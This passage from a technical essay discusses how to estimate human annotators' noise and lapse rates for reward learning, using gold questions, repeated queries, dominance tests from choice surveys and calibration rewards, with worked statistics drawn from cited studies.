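A learner cannot separate λ from β using questions of only one difficulty, however many answers it collects. An error rate of 2.2% fits both an annotator with x = 6 who lapses on 4% of questions and one with x = 3.8 who never lapses. Two levels of difficulty are enough if the questions are well chosen. Suppose an annotator errs on 2% of trivial questions and 10% of moderate ones. The trivial questions give λ = 4%. Random answers therefore account for two percentage points of the errors on the moderate questions, and the other eight come from the 96% of answers that were attentive. The error rate among attentive answers is then 8.3%, which gives x = 2.4 for the moderate questions. Dividing x by their reward gap gives β.

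Trivial questions are best for measuring λ. When λ is 4%, a trivial question provides more than six times as much information about λ as a question at x = 2.4, and a tie provides none. Even so, λ is hard to estimate precisely because lapses are rare. An annotator with λ = 4% will make about two mistakes on average in 100 trivial questions, and has a 13% chance of making none.

Wichmann and Hill accept that their estimates of the lapse rate are poor, since they estimate it only to keep it from distorting the slope. Prins disputes that this works, reporting in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that an attempt to replicate the result found systematic bias in thresholds and slopes even with the lapse rate free to vary, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the stimuli. An adaptive method that assumes a fixed lapse rate tends not to ask trivial questions, so its data contain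 little information about λ. The guide to the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting psychometric functions, also warns that without trials near the top of the curve, the data contain virtually no information about the lapse rate.

Making the adaptive method target the lapse rate λ overcorrects, because it uses many trials to estimate a parameter that is not of interest in itself. Prins's compromise keeps λ in the grid of possible parameter values but scores each stimulus only by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the threshold and slope. The program then shows a trivial stimulus only when a better estimate of λ would improve the estimates of those two parameters. Prins also recommends fitting a single lapse rate to all of an observer's data, which would let a reward learner pool an annotator's answers to trivial questions from every task.

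An adaptive learner has to account for lapses as it selects queries, rather than correct for them later. Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, built an adaptive method on a logistic choice model much like the one here and applied it to data from macaque monkeys judging motion. Their method needed far fewer trials than random selection, but adaptive selection failed when the fitted model omitted lapses.

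Research on annotators uses both noise models but does not always match the questions to them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes one annotator who sometimes answers at random, which is the lapse model, and another with a temperature. For monitoring either, it recommends questions with highly certain answers, and it uses a reward model to pick the pairs with the most confident predictions. Such pairs are good for detecting random answers, but they are good for measuring temperature only if they are not too easy. In most of the six datasets tested, human annotators agreed with the reward model on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. Agreement near 100% would mean that the pairs are too easy for measuring temperature. Even agreement at the ideal 92% could come from a mixture of trivial pairs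 and pairs that the reward model got wrong, which would be much less useful.

### Dominated options in choice surveys

Health economists have asked thousands of people trivial questions in discrete choice experiments, where respondents choose between treatments or services described by attributes such as cost, benefit and risk. Many of these surveys include a dominated option, one that is no better than the alternative on any attribute and worse on at least one. Anyone who wants a cheap and safe treatment should reject an option that is more expensive and riskier, however they weigh cost against safety. The researcher therefore knows which option is better without knowing the respondent's weights, but not how much better it is.

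*Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 such experiments from 2015, 28 of which included a dominance test. In the 14 studies whose researchers supplied data, between 0% and 21% of respondents chose the dominated option. Only one study exceeded 10%, and its test was faulty because neither option dominated the other.

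Individual studies give similar figures. In *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease*, no patient failed either of two tests. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, the failure rate ranged from 3% for pharmacy students to 8% for nursing students. If every failure was a lapse and there were two options, the 3% and 8% rates imply λ of about 6% and 16%.

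Some failures look like lapses. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 respondents chose a dominated option, and one of them picked the more expensive programme and gave the reason "costs less".

Tervonen and colleagues also calculated how many failures the logistic model would predict, using the weights fitted to each survey and the resulting reward gap in the dominance test. Respondents failed less often than predicted in seven of the 14 studies, about as often in five, and more often in two. In one of those two, the model predicted hardly any failures. Lapses produce this pattern because respondents who answer the other questions consistently still slip on the trivial one.

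The seven studies with fewer failures than predicted are harder to explain by lapses, which can only add mistakes. Differences in taste are a likely cause. A model that fits one set of weights to everybody treats disagreement about how to trade cost against safety as noise, so it underestimates how consistent each person is. People who disagree about that trade-off still agree that the dominated option is worse. If this is right, a β fitted to a crowd's trade-offs will predict too many mistakes on dominated options, and a β measured on dominated options will be too high for predicting how often two people agree about a trade-off.

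In 46% of the studies with a dominance test, researchers excluded respondents for failing it, either alone or in combination with other tests. A single trivial question is weak grounds for exclusion. Suppose 5% of respondents click at random throughout and the rest do so on 4% of questions. Half of the first group will pass a test with two options, and about 43% of those who fail will be ordinary respondents who slipped on that question. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022) found in four new surveys that dominance tests were unreliable for screening. A test based on how well a fitted model predicts all of a respondent's answers did better in nearly every scenario, and it needs no extra questions. However, the benchmark for identifying bad respondents was also a fitted choice model, which may have favoured the model-based test.

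An annotator can fail a calibration question without making an error. In *Guidance or Misdirection?*, Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026) surveyed 626 patients with heart failure, who could choose one of two implanted devices or no device. In a practice question, neither device had any benefit and both carried risks, yet 340 patients (54%) chose one. If these were all random clicks among the three options, λ would have to be 81%. The researchers told half of the 340 that the device would not improve their daily activities and could kill them or cause complications, then let them choose again, and 71% of them stayed with a device.

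Many of these patients may have assumed that a device must have some benefit the survey didn't list, or preferred any treatment to none. Their answers were wrong only if the listed attributes were all that mattered. Annotators of chatbot answers could fail a supposedly trivial question in the same way, by caring about something the question's writer overlooked. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues therefore recommend treating failures as unexpected responses to investigate further.

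In the heart-failure survey, patients who were corrected were about 25% less consistent on later questions than those who made the same choice but were not corrected. Telling annotators that they have failed a calibration question may therefore change the β that the question was supposed to measure.

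## Asking the same question again

The calibration questions described so far rely on someone other than the annotator to decide which option is better, and the heart-failure survey showed that this person can overlook something the annotator cares about. A repeated query avoids this problem. If an annotator picks A on Monday and B on Thursday without having changed their mind, one of the answers was a mistake, whichever option is better.

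### From agreement to accuracy

Let p be the probability that an annotator picks the better option. If the two answers are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of a match is

a = p² + (1 − p)².

The same formula applied to two experts judging one research report, but two experts can also disagree because their tastes differ. With one person giving both answers, taste drops out. Solving for p gives

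p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If an annotator repeats their choice on 82% of comparisons, then 2a − 1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and p is 90%. The odds of a right answer are 9 to 1, so βΔ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The mismatch rate of 18% is nearly twice the error rate, because a mistake in either answer produces a mismatch.

Repeated questions give a less precise estimate of p than the same number of gold questions, whose answers the learner already knows. Suppose a learner can collect 2m answers. It can ask 2m gold questions, or ask m ordinary comparisons twice each. With gold questions, the estimate of p has variance p(1 − p)/2m. With repeats, the observed agreement has variance a(1 − a)/m, and converting agreement to p multiplies that by 1/(4(2a − 1)), the squared slope of the formula for p. Since 1 − a equals 2p(1 − p), the variance with repeats is a/(2a − 1) times the variance with gold questions.

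| Picks the better option | βΔ | Repeats the same choice | Variance compared with gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 52% | 13 times |
| 70% | 0.8 | 58% | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 1.4 | 68% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 2.2 | 82% | 1.3 times |
| 95% | 2.9 | 90.5% | 1.1 times |

Repeated questions are almost as good as gold questions when the annotator is usually right, but nearly useless close to a tie. If the annotator's chance of being right, p, rises from 50% to 60%, agreement between repeats rises only from 50% to 52%. With 50 repeated pairs, an annotator who is right 60% of the time has about a one in three chance of giving the same answer on fewer than half of them, in which case the formula has no solution. The best repeated questions for measuring β are therefore a little easier than the best gold questions, with βΔ ≈ 2.7 instead of 2.4. At that difficulty, annotators repeat their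 choice about 89% of the time, and each answer carries 85% as much information about β as an answer to the best gold question.

Asking each pair three times instead of twice helps, because two matching answers out of three suggest which option the annotator prefers. For the same total number of answers, the variance at p = 60% falls from 13 times that of gold questions to 7 times.

The formula also assumes all pairs are equally hard. Suppose an annotator is right 99% of the time on half the pairs and 60% of the time on the other half. Their average agreement is 75%, which the formula converts to an error rate of 15%, but the true average error rate is 20.5%. Mixing careful and careless annotators has the same effect, so using one agreement rate for a whole crowd makes the crowd look more accurate than it is.

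### Consistent but wrong

An annotator who picks the better option 10% of the time repeats their choice 82% of the time, the same rate as one who picks it 90% of the time. The formula for p takes the larger of these two solutions, which assumes that the annotator does better than chance.

The same ambiguity arises in political science. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, consider "defiers", respondents who always report the opposite of what they prefer. Their answers look exactly like those of respondents who never err. Clayton and colleagues dismiss defiers as implausible in opinion surveys, but annotators who work from written instructions can more easily be wrong every time, by misunderstanding a rule. Someone who mistakenly believes that longer answers should win will pick them every time the question is repeated,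 so repeats can't reveal the mistake. Gold questions can.

Like any other ordinary comparison, a repeat also determines only the product βΔ.

### One pair for every annotator

Answers to a shared pair put every annotator's β on one scale, and Freedman and colleagues use repeats of one such pair to estimate it. Let P be the share of an annotator's answers that favour the worse option. The estimate is

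β̂ = ln(1/P − 1),

which is the annotator's log-odds of being right. The proof shifts and stretches the rewards so that the worse option is worth 0 and the better one 1, and changes β to compensate. No choice probability changes, so P = 1/(1 + e^β̂), and solving for β̂ gives the formula. Each estimate is then the annotator's β measured in units of the gap between those two options.

Freedman and colleagues simulated 100 runs of 1,000 steps each, and only some of those steps were questions. They conclude from the mean squared error of 0.061 that the procedure is accurate. But they rescaled the larger estimate to exactly 1, so nearly all the error must be in the other annotator's estimate. If the average covers both annotators, that estimate is typically off by about 0.35, when the true value is 0.01.

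The procedure fails when an annotator never errs. P is then zero and the estimate is infinite, so rescaling by the largest estimate sets everyone else's β to zero. This can easily happen. In the conference-recommendation example, one adviser has a β of 50 and the two closest options are three units apart, so this adviser would err with probability e^(−150). A common statistical remedy is to add half an answer to each count, which gives an estimate for βΔ of 3.7 after 20 right answers out of 20 and 5.3 after 100 out of 100. These estimates depend more on the number of questions asked than on the annotator. It is more honest to report a lower bound. Twenty right answers out of 20 rule out error rates above about 14% (with 95% confidence), so βΔ is at least 1.8.

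No single pair suits both a very noisy annotator and a very consistent one, because the ideal reward gap is inversely proportional to β. People also remember their earlier answers, so they won't judge the same pair afresh 50 times. Asking every annotator about several pairs of varying difficulty, a few times each, reduces both problems. Repetition is less of a problem when the annotators have no memory, as with the COVID-19 tests in the vaccine case study.

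### Repeats compared with expert checks

Companies usually check annotators by having an expert review some of their work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with asking annotators the same question again. The paper models an annotator who answers a share η of comparisons carefully and the rest at random, so η corresponds to 1 − λ in the lapse model. The company wants to know, for instance, whether η is at least 95% or at most 80%.

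In expert-based monitoring, the company draws n of the annotator's answers at random, an expert judges the same comparisons, and the company counts how often the expert and the annotator agree. In self-consistency monitoring, the company slips n duplicate comparisons into the annotator's queue and counts how often the annotator gives the same answer both times.

Expert checks work badly when opinion is divided. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two chatbot answers, and the annotator and the expert are both drawn at random from that population. If the annotator answers carefully, the two agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If the annotator clicks at random, they agree 50% of the time. Telling 52% from 50% takes thousands of comparisons. When the same question is asked twice, an annotator who clicks at random still gives the same answer 50% of the time, but a careful annotator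 with firm views almost always does, even if half the population disagrees with them.

In general, the probability of a match is (1 + c̄η)/2 for expert checks and (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2 for repeats. Here c̄ measures how strongly the annotator's and the expert's leanings coincide, averaged over the comparisons. It is 0.04 in the example and 1 if everybody agrees on everything. The number δ measures how unstable careful answers are, with 0 for someone who always repeats a careful answer and 1 for someone whose careful answers are no more repeatable than coin tosses. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating η cannot shrink faster than

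expert checks: 1/(c̄√n), repeats: 1/((1 − δ)√n).

Repeats have the smaller bound whenever 1 − δ exceeds c̄. With δ = 0.1 and c̄ = 0.04, matching the accuracy of repeats would take about 500 times as many expert checks.

Another bound applies to any expert-based test, even one that uses the share of the population that prefers each answer. With n checks per annotator, the chance of passing a careless annotator plus the chance of failing a careful one is at least ½e^(−nD), where D measures how distinguishable the two annotators' answers are on an average comparison. On three of four preference datasets, the company would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator to reduce this sum to a reasonable level. If annotators produce 1,000 answers a week, the experts might as well do the annotation themselves. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences are clear, far fewer checks are enough.

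The case for repeats depends on δ, and Liu and colleagues assume values for it in their comparison. The match rate determines only the product η(1 − δ), so a rate of 95% fits both an annotator who is always careful but slightly unstable (δ = 0.1) and one who is perfectly stable but careless on 10% of comparisons. Their formula also assumes that an annotator is careless either both times they see a comparison or neither time. If attention lapses independently each time, a perfectly stable annotator who is careful 80% of the time (η = 80%, δ = 0) will match on 82% of repeats, and the formula will give η = 64%.

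Preferences can split 50/50 because people hold firm but opposite views, or because everyone finds the two answers about equally good. In the first case, δ is small and repeats work well. In the second, each person is close to a tie, so δ is close to 1 and both repeats and expert checks fail.

### How often people agree with themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured the stability of people's answers to questions that divide people. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients switching sides and the order of their attributes shuffled. The analysis covered the 52 people who answered at least 300 questions.

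One pair split the answers 53% to 47%, yet on average a participant gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. That figure is the average share of each person's more frequent choice, not the agreement rate a, and someone tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on it. Given how much participants varied, it corresponds to repeat agreement of roughly 80%, whereas two different people would agree on that pair about half the time. So most of the division came from firm, opposite views. Across the three controversial pairs, the formulas of Liu and colleagues imply that expert checks would need more than 40 times as many comparisons as repeats. It is not known whether chatbot answers divide people in the same way, since moral views may be firmer than views about prose.

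On three pairs chosen to be easy, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted weights to each person's choices. On the controversial pairs, people answered more consistently when their own weights put the two patients further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54), as the logistic model predicts. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the changes, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 for their usual ones.

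Clayton and colleagues studied conjoint surveys, in which respondents choose between two profiles with randomly assigned attributes, such as profiles of job-seeking immigrants or election candidates. They reran eight published surveys with 3,289 respondents, adding a sixth question that repeated the first with the profiles swapped. Agreement between the two answers ranged from 73.0% to 80.7% and averaged 77%, which implies an error rate of about 13%. Respondents were more consistent on conventional questions about party and policy, with agreement of 87% to 97%, compared with 79.5% for profiles on similar topics.

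These figures are low for self-consistency monitoring. An average of 77% makes η(1 − δ) equal to 0.54. If all respondents were careful, δ would be 0.46, much larger than the small value Liu and colleagues expect. Widespread carelessness is less likely, since the surveys had already dropped people who failed an attention check.

Clayton and colleagues found no sign that agreement depends on which profiles people compare, except in artificially extreme cases. This seems to contradict the logistic model, under which wider gaps mean fewer errors. In one test, they estimated agreement for 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.23. But with about 50 respondents per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, chance moves each estimate by around four to six percentage points, so true rates that varied by about three points would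 produce roughly that correlation. Averaging over respondents also hides most of the effect of wider gaps, because a pair that is a near-tie for one reader may be an easy choice for another. Boerstler and colleagues could detect the effect because they fitted weights to each person separately.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the 68.0% agreement on chatbot answers after three days varied with the strength of the original preference. People chose the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had called one response much better, but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called one slightly better. Random choices between the two sides would match in at least 17 of 29 cases almost one time in four. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. Converting the two rates gives βΔ of about 1.7 and 0.9, as if a "much better" pair were twice as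 far apart as a "slightly better" one. Both values are probably too low, since the second session also allowed "about the same", which counted as a mismatch.

Such measurements are rare. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count which found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, reported repeat agreement. A practitioner interviewed for the paper called the check "low-hanging fruit".

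### Memory, order and delay

The agreement formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. An annotator who recognises a question may copy their old answer to look consistent. Suppose an annotator with p = 80% does this on a quarter of the repeats. Agreement rises from 68% to 76%, the estimate of p rises to 86%, and the estimate of β is 31% too high.

Clayton and colleagues report that none of their 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice, even though only a few other questions came in between. The large sample makes this evidence look stronger than it is. In the survey that probed hardest, 134 people explained how they had reached their last choice, but they were not asked whether they had seen it before. People can also be influenced by an earlier answer without noticing.

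Swapping the two options makes it harder for annotators to copy their earlier answer, because they have to remember its content and not just its position. It also exposes position habits. An annotator who always clicks on the left will match every time if the order stays the same and never if it is reversed. In three surveys that randomised the order of the repeat, Clayton and colleagues found agreement two to three percentage points higher without the swap. They consider this difference too small to matter for their corrections, but swapping takes no extra effort.

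Leaving more time between the two answers makes people less likely to remember their first answer but gives them longer to change their minds. In a housing survey of volunteers, Clayton and colleagues found 88% agreement within one sitting and 79% between sessions. Those rates imply βΔ of 2.7 and 2.0, so the delay changes the estimate of β by about a quarter. Memory may have inflated agreement within the sitting, or real changes of opinion may have lowered it between sessions. The people who came back for a later session may also have differed from those who didn't.

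Researchers can tell noise from a change of mind if they have ten answers to the same question, but not if they have only two. An annotator with a noisy but fixed preference switches back and forth, while one who has changed their mind switches once and keeps the new answer. Doing the work may itself shift annotators' standards. A practitioner quoted in *Data Annotation as Measurement* says that people's understanding of what they are labelling changes as they go along, and so considers repeats especially important for subjective tasks.

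*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines a long delay with reversed order. Its annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. This result is weaker than it sounds, because two ratings picked at random from such a scale fall within one point of each other 52% of the time. To estimate p, a learner needs the rate of exact agreement on a choice between two options.

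Paraphrasing the question is another way to hide a repeat, and it is common when the annotator is a language model. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) measures agreement across repeated runs of one prompt separately from agreement across prompts with the same meaning. The two can differ widely. A model set to give its most likely answer every time will repeat its answer to an identical prompt, even if a slight rewording would reverse it. Paraphrases can reveal this sensitivity to wording, but the mismatches between them mix it with noise, and a careless paraphrase may change which option is better.

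### Measuring consistency without repeats

Repeats take time and money, and tired or distracted annotators may answer them carelessly. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) raises these objections and uses transitivity instead. An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot be following a single reward function without error, and this check requires no repeated questions. However, such loops are rare, and even random answers form one only a quarter of the time. If A beats B by βΔ = 2.2 and B beats C by the same amount, the three answers form a loop only 2% of the time, whereas repeating either of those comparisons gives a mismatch 18% of the time.

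Clayton and colleagues offer another method, which works on surveys without repeated questions. In one housing survey, each proposal had seven attributes. For every pair of questions answered by the same person, they counted how many attributes differed and plotted how often the person made the same choice. Every pair differed in at least three attributes, so they fitted a straight line through the points for three to seven and extended it to zero, where the questions would be identical. In all eight surveys, the estimate at zero was close to the agreement they had measured with real repeats. A robot's trajectories have measurable features that could serve the same purpose, but pairs of chatbot answers have no such list of attributes.

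## Questions whose answer is known in advance

Unlike repeated queries and transitivity checks, gold questions can reveal a misunderstanding that an annotator repeats every time. They measure the annotator's accuracy, p. To estimate β from p, the learner also needs to know the size of the reward gap. A gold question with a known gap is an anchor comparison.

### From accuracy to β

Solving p = σ(βΔ) for β gives

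β = ln(p/(1 − p)) / Δ.

Suppose an annotator gets 46 of 50 gold questions right. The log-odds are ln(46/4) ≈ 2.4. If the options in every question are one unit apart, β is 2.4, and if they are two units apart, β is 1.2.

Gold questions without known gaps can still show which of two annotators is more consistent, but not by how much, unless all the gaps are equal. Suppose half the questions have a gap of one unit and half have a gap of five. Annotators with β of 1 and 2 will answer 86% and 94% of the questions correctly. The ratio of their log-odds is 1.5, although one annotator is twice as consistent as the other. The learner has to fit β using each question's gap to get the right ratio.

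*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* creates a known gap with money. It considers an electricity grid operator that pays households to change their heating or cooling and needs to learn how much discomfort each change causes. To measure β, the operator offers a household the same change at two different payments. The discomfort cancels out, so Δ is the difference in payment, and the household picks the higher payment with probability σ(βΔ). The operator estimates β from these choices, then divides the weights it learned from ordinary comparisons by β to express discomfort in dollars.

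Almost anyone will take six dollars over five for the same inconvenience, even if they find it hard to weigh a cold bedroom against a cold kitchen. The estimate of β would therefore be enormous, and the discomfort would seem to cost almost nothing. Varying the payment on an ordinary comparison would be safer, and the paper's formula also allows it. Suppose a household picks A over B 73% of the time at equal pay, but only 27% of the time when B pays two dollars more. The log-odds fall from 1 to −1, so β is 1 per dollar. The household's mistakes now come from the difficulty of weighing A against B, which is what β should measure.

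### Experts, weaker options and facts

Many gold answers come from agreement among judges. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots know when to apply a user's stored preferences, had three people label each case and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Unanimity is weaker evidence on hard questions than on easy ones. If three judges are each independently right 80% of the time, their unanimous verdict is wrong 1.5% of the time, but if each is right only 60% of the time, it is wrong 23% of the time.

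Language models are cheaper judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures how far models favour their own answers, combined the verdicts of three models into gold judgments and checked them against human judgments on 100 comparisons. The gold judgments gave one chatbot a win rate of 66%, and people gave it 63%. But the two agreed on only 74 of the 100 comparisons, and unrelated judgments with the same win rates would agree on about 54 by chance. The paper regards this as validation. That level of agreement may be good enough for estimating a win rate, where errors in opposite directions cancel, but each gold question needs a correct answer.

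A developer can also make one option worse on purpose. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, do this for chatbot users who compare two answers to their own questions. Nobody can prepare gold for a question that a user has yet to ask. However, if one answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, attentive users should favour the stronger model overall. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which attentive users prefer the stronger model. A user who answers a share η of comparisons carefully and the rest at random picks the stronger model with probability

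½ + η(μ − ½).

Let η be the share of comparisons a user answers attentively, and μ the probability that an attentive user picks the known answer. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1, μ = 0.6) or careless on 80% of comparisons (η = 0.2, μ = 1). To separate these cases, Cai and Li estimate μ from expert labels and suggest that a few tens are enough. That is too few to measure η well. If μ is 0.7, an estimate from 30 labels could easily be 0.78, which would make a fully attentive user appear attentive only about 70% of the time. This error is the same for every user, so it doesn't change their ranking if the users ask similar kinds of question.

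A pair of answers can serve as a gold question when one is true and the other false, as with the two answers about South Africa's president. A program can produce many such pairs by changing a name or a number in a correct answer. But these questions test knowledge as well as care, so an annotator who doesn't follow South African politics may get that question wrong and still judge everything else consistently.

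### Giving the annotator a reward to pursue

Experts and facts can establish which option is better, but seldom by how much. The gap is known exactly if the annotator is pursuing a reward that the researchers made up. Ghosal and colleagues built a calibration phase on this idea in 2022. Their annotators judged paths across a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and a reward function gave each of four colours a value. The researchers chose four reward functions at random, revealed each one to the annotator, and asked five queries about it. They then fitted β to the 20 answers by maximum likelihood. For comparisons, this means finding the β that maximises

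Σ ln σ(βΔ_i),

where Δ_i is the reward of the chosen path minus that of the rejected one, so it is negative for a mistake. At the best β, the total reward that the model expects the annotator's choices to earn equals the total that they did earn. With β in hand, the learner asked five further queries about a reward it did not know and tried to infer it.

On simulated annotators, the mean error in β was 0.06 for comparisons and slightly smaller for demonstrations, where the annotator steers a path, and emergency stops, where the annotator halts one. Twenty comparisons usually can't achieve an error as small as 0.06. Even at the ideal difficulty, they leave a typical error of about a third of β, so the figure is plausible only for annotators with a β of around 0.2 or less, or with more answers. Still, when annotators were very noisy, a learner with the fitted β inferred rewards much better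 than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that estimating β requires a calibration reward like this, because β is not identifiable without one. This claim is slightly too strong, since any anchor comparison or other fixed unit of reward would also work.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

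In the same simulations, assuming β = 1 did serious harm when the true β was lower than 1 but little harm when it was higher. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with three propositions. One is that a higher assumed β, written β̂, makes the learner more confident. Another is that if the annotator picks an option that is worse by Δ, the probability of that answer under the true reward is at most e^(−β̂Δ), so the true reward loses credibility exponentially as β̂ rises.

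The remaining proposition, that the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate for any β̂ if the annotator never errs, doesn't hold in general. Suppose two paths differ only in their number of blue tiles, and the annotator correctly picks the one with more. For any finite β̂ above zero, that answer is most likely under the reward that assigns blue tiles the highest value, even if the true reward assigns them only a small positive value. A weaker claim is enough for the argument. A correct answer always has a probability of at least one half under the true reward and at most 1 under any other, so it can shift the odds against the true reward by at most a factor of two. A mistake can shift them by a factor of e^(β̂Δ), which grows without bound as β̂ increases.

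Overestimating β can harm the learner much more than underestimating it by the same factor. Suppose an annotator with β = 1 compares two options whose rewards differ by one unit, and the learner initially gives each option a 50% chance of being better. The learner's score is −ln of the probability it assigns to the truth after the answer, so lower is better. On average, it scores 0.58 if it assumes the correct β, 0.66 if its β is six times too low, and 1.62 if its β is six times too high. Ignoring the answer would score 0.69, so the learner with the high β would do better not to ask.

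*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, found a similar asymmetry. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With more data, using the correct value mattered more. But in the simulations of Ghosal and colleagues, underestimating β made the inferred reward values less accurate, even though the behaviour they led to was about as good.

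### Whether artificial rewards work on people

Calibration helps only if the β measured under one reward also holds under another. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on demonstrations from simulated people with systematic biases. For short-sighted people, who undervalue later rewards, the fitted β hardly changed between rewards, and calibration usually helped. For optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, the fitted β varied more and calibration brought no improvement. They also simulated people who were both short-sighted and swayed by extreme moments, and measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the learner missed. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases.

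The researchers then tested calibration on seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. They fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Calibration improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by having the controls slip. It made no difference to learning from comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly.

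Ghosal and colleagues doubt the approach will always be practical, since it assumes researchers can "incept" a reward into someone's head. They cite a driving simulator where such calibration had worked, but expect it to be difficult elsewhere. The approach may also measure a different kind of error from the one people make when judging by their own wishes. Someone told that blue tiles are worth three points can add up the points, so their mistakes will be slips of attention or arithmetic rather than the result of not being sure how much they want each thing.

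Even when people understand the reward, researchers may be wrong about the gap between two options. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) taught people the reward function for a delivery van on a grid, removed those who did badly on a comprehension test, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Most reward learning assumes that people compare the total reward along each path. Regret, or how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions, fitted the participants' choices better.

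Total reward and regret can disagree about which path is better. Suppose the van loses a point per move, gains one per coin, and earns 50 for reaching its destination. One path makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. The other makes three moves towards it, for a total of −3. The path with the coins is two points better by total reward, but it leaves the van six moves further from the destination than the direct path does, so it is four points worse by regret. If an annotator picks the direct path 90% of the time, β is 0.55 when calculated from regret and −1.1 when calculated from total reward. The negative value would make a careful annotator appear to prefer worse paths. This problem mostly disappears when annotators compare single chatbot answers, because there are no later moves to consider.

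Researchers can also teach people which measure to use. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught groups of ten people to judge by either total reward or regret, and their choices moved towards the measure they had learned. But when people learned the regret rule in one game and then gave preferences in another with different rewards, they followed it no more closely than untrained people did. They also found it harder to concentrate than the group taught to use total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the result, although the untrained people already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. A calibration phase also asks people to learn one reward and then switch to another. If it tires them, their β will be lower in the main task.

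### Gold questions as a test of effort

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues consider a company that pays annotators a bonus for doing well on hidden gold questions. They recommend gold questions whose answers are certain and whose format matches the other questions, because annotators who recognized the gold questions could save their effort for them.

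Annotators' incentives limit how reliable such a test can be. If an annotator's effort were fixed at a level above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But an annotator who is almost sure to pass will reduce their effort until they are only just above the mark. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the test result then falls only as 1/√(n log n), so going from 10 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. They advise using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites an older rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of answers, or 20 for someone who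 answers 400.

Liu and colleagues tested their criteria on 90 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers, judged which answer in each pair was safer, and earned a bonus of half the base pay for getting both gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two gold pairs with a line added telling them which answer to select, like the attention checks common in surveys. The table gives people's accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

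| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of question separated better annotators from worse ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the hidden type does this better, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference between better and worse annotators varies by four points between the two types. With 45 people per group and seven questions each, chance alone typically moves that gap by five points or more.

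### Certain answers and informative ones

Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the pairs that a reward model picks as gold. In both gold pairs of the Prolific experiment, the model gave the better answer a probability above 99.99%. If those probabilities are right, βΔ is at least 9.2 for a typical annotator. Someone with half that annotator's β would still err only about 1% of the time, so answers to these questions provide almost no information about β.

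The best questions for measuring β are ones that the annotator gets right about 92% of the time. The company can still be nearly certain of the answers if it relies on many judges instead of a wide gap between the options. If 15 people judge a pair and each is independently right 92% of the time, the majority will be wrong less than once in 100,000 tries, while a single annotator will make enough mistakes for the company to estimate their β. However, this works only if the dissenting 8% are making errors. If they have different tastes, more votes will show how large the majority is, but not that it is right.

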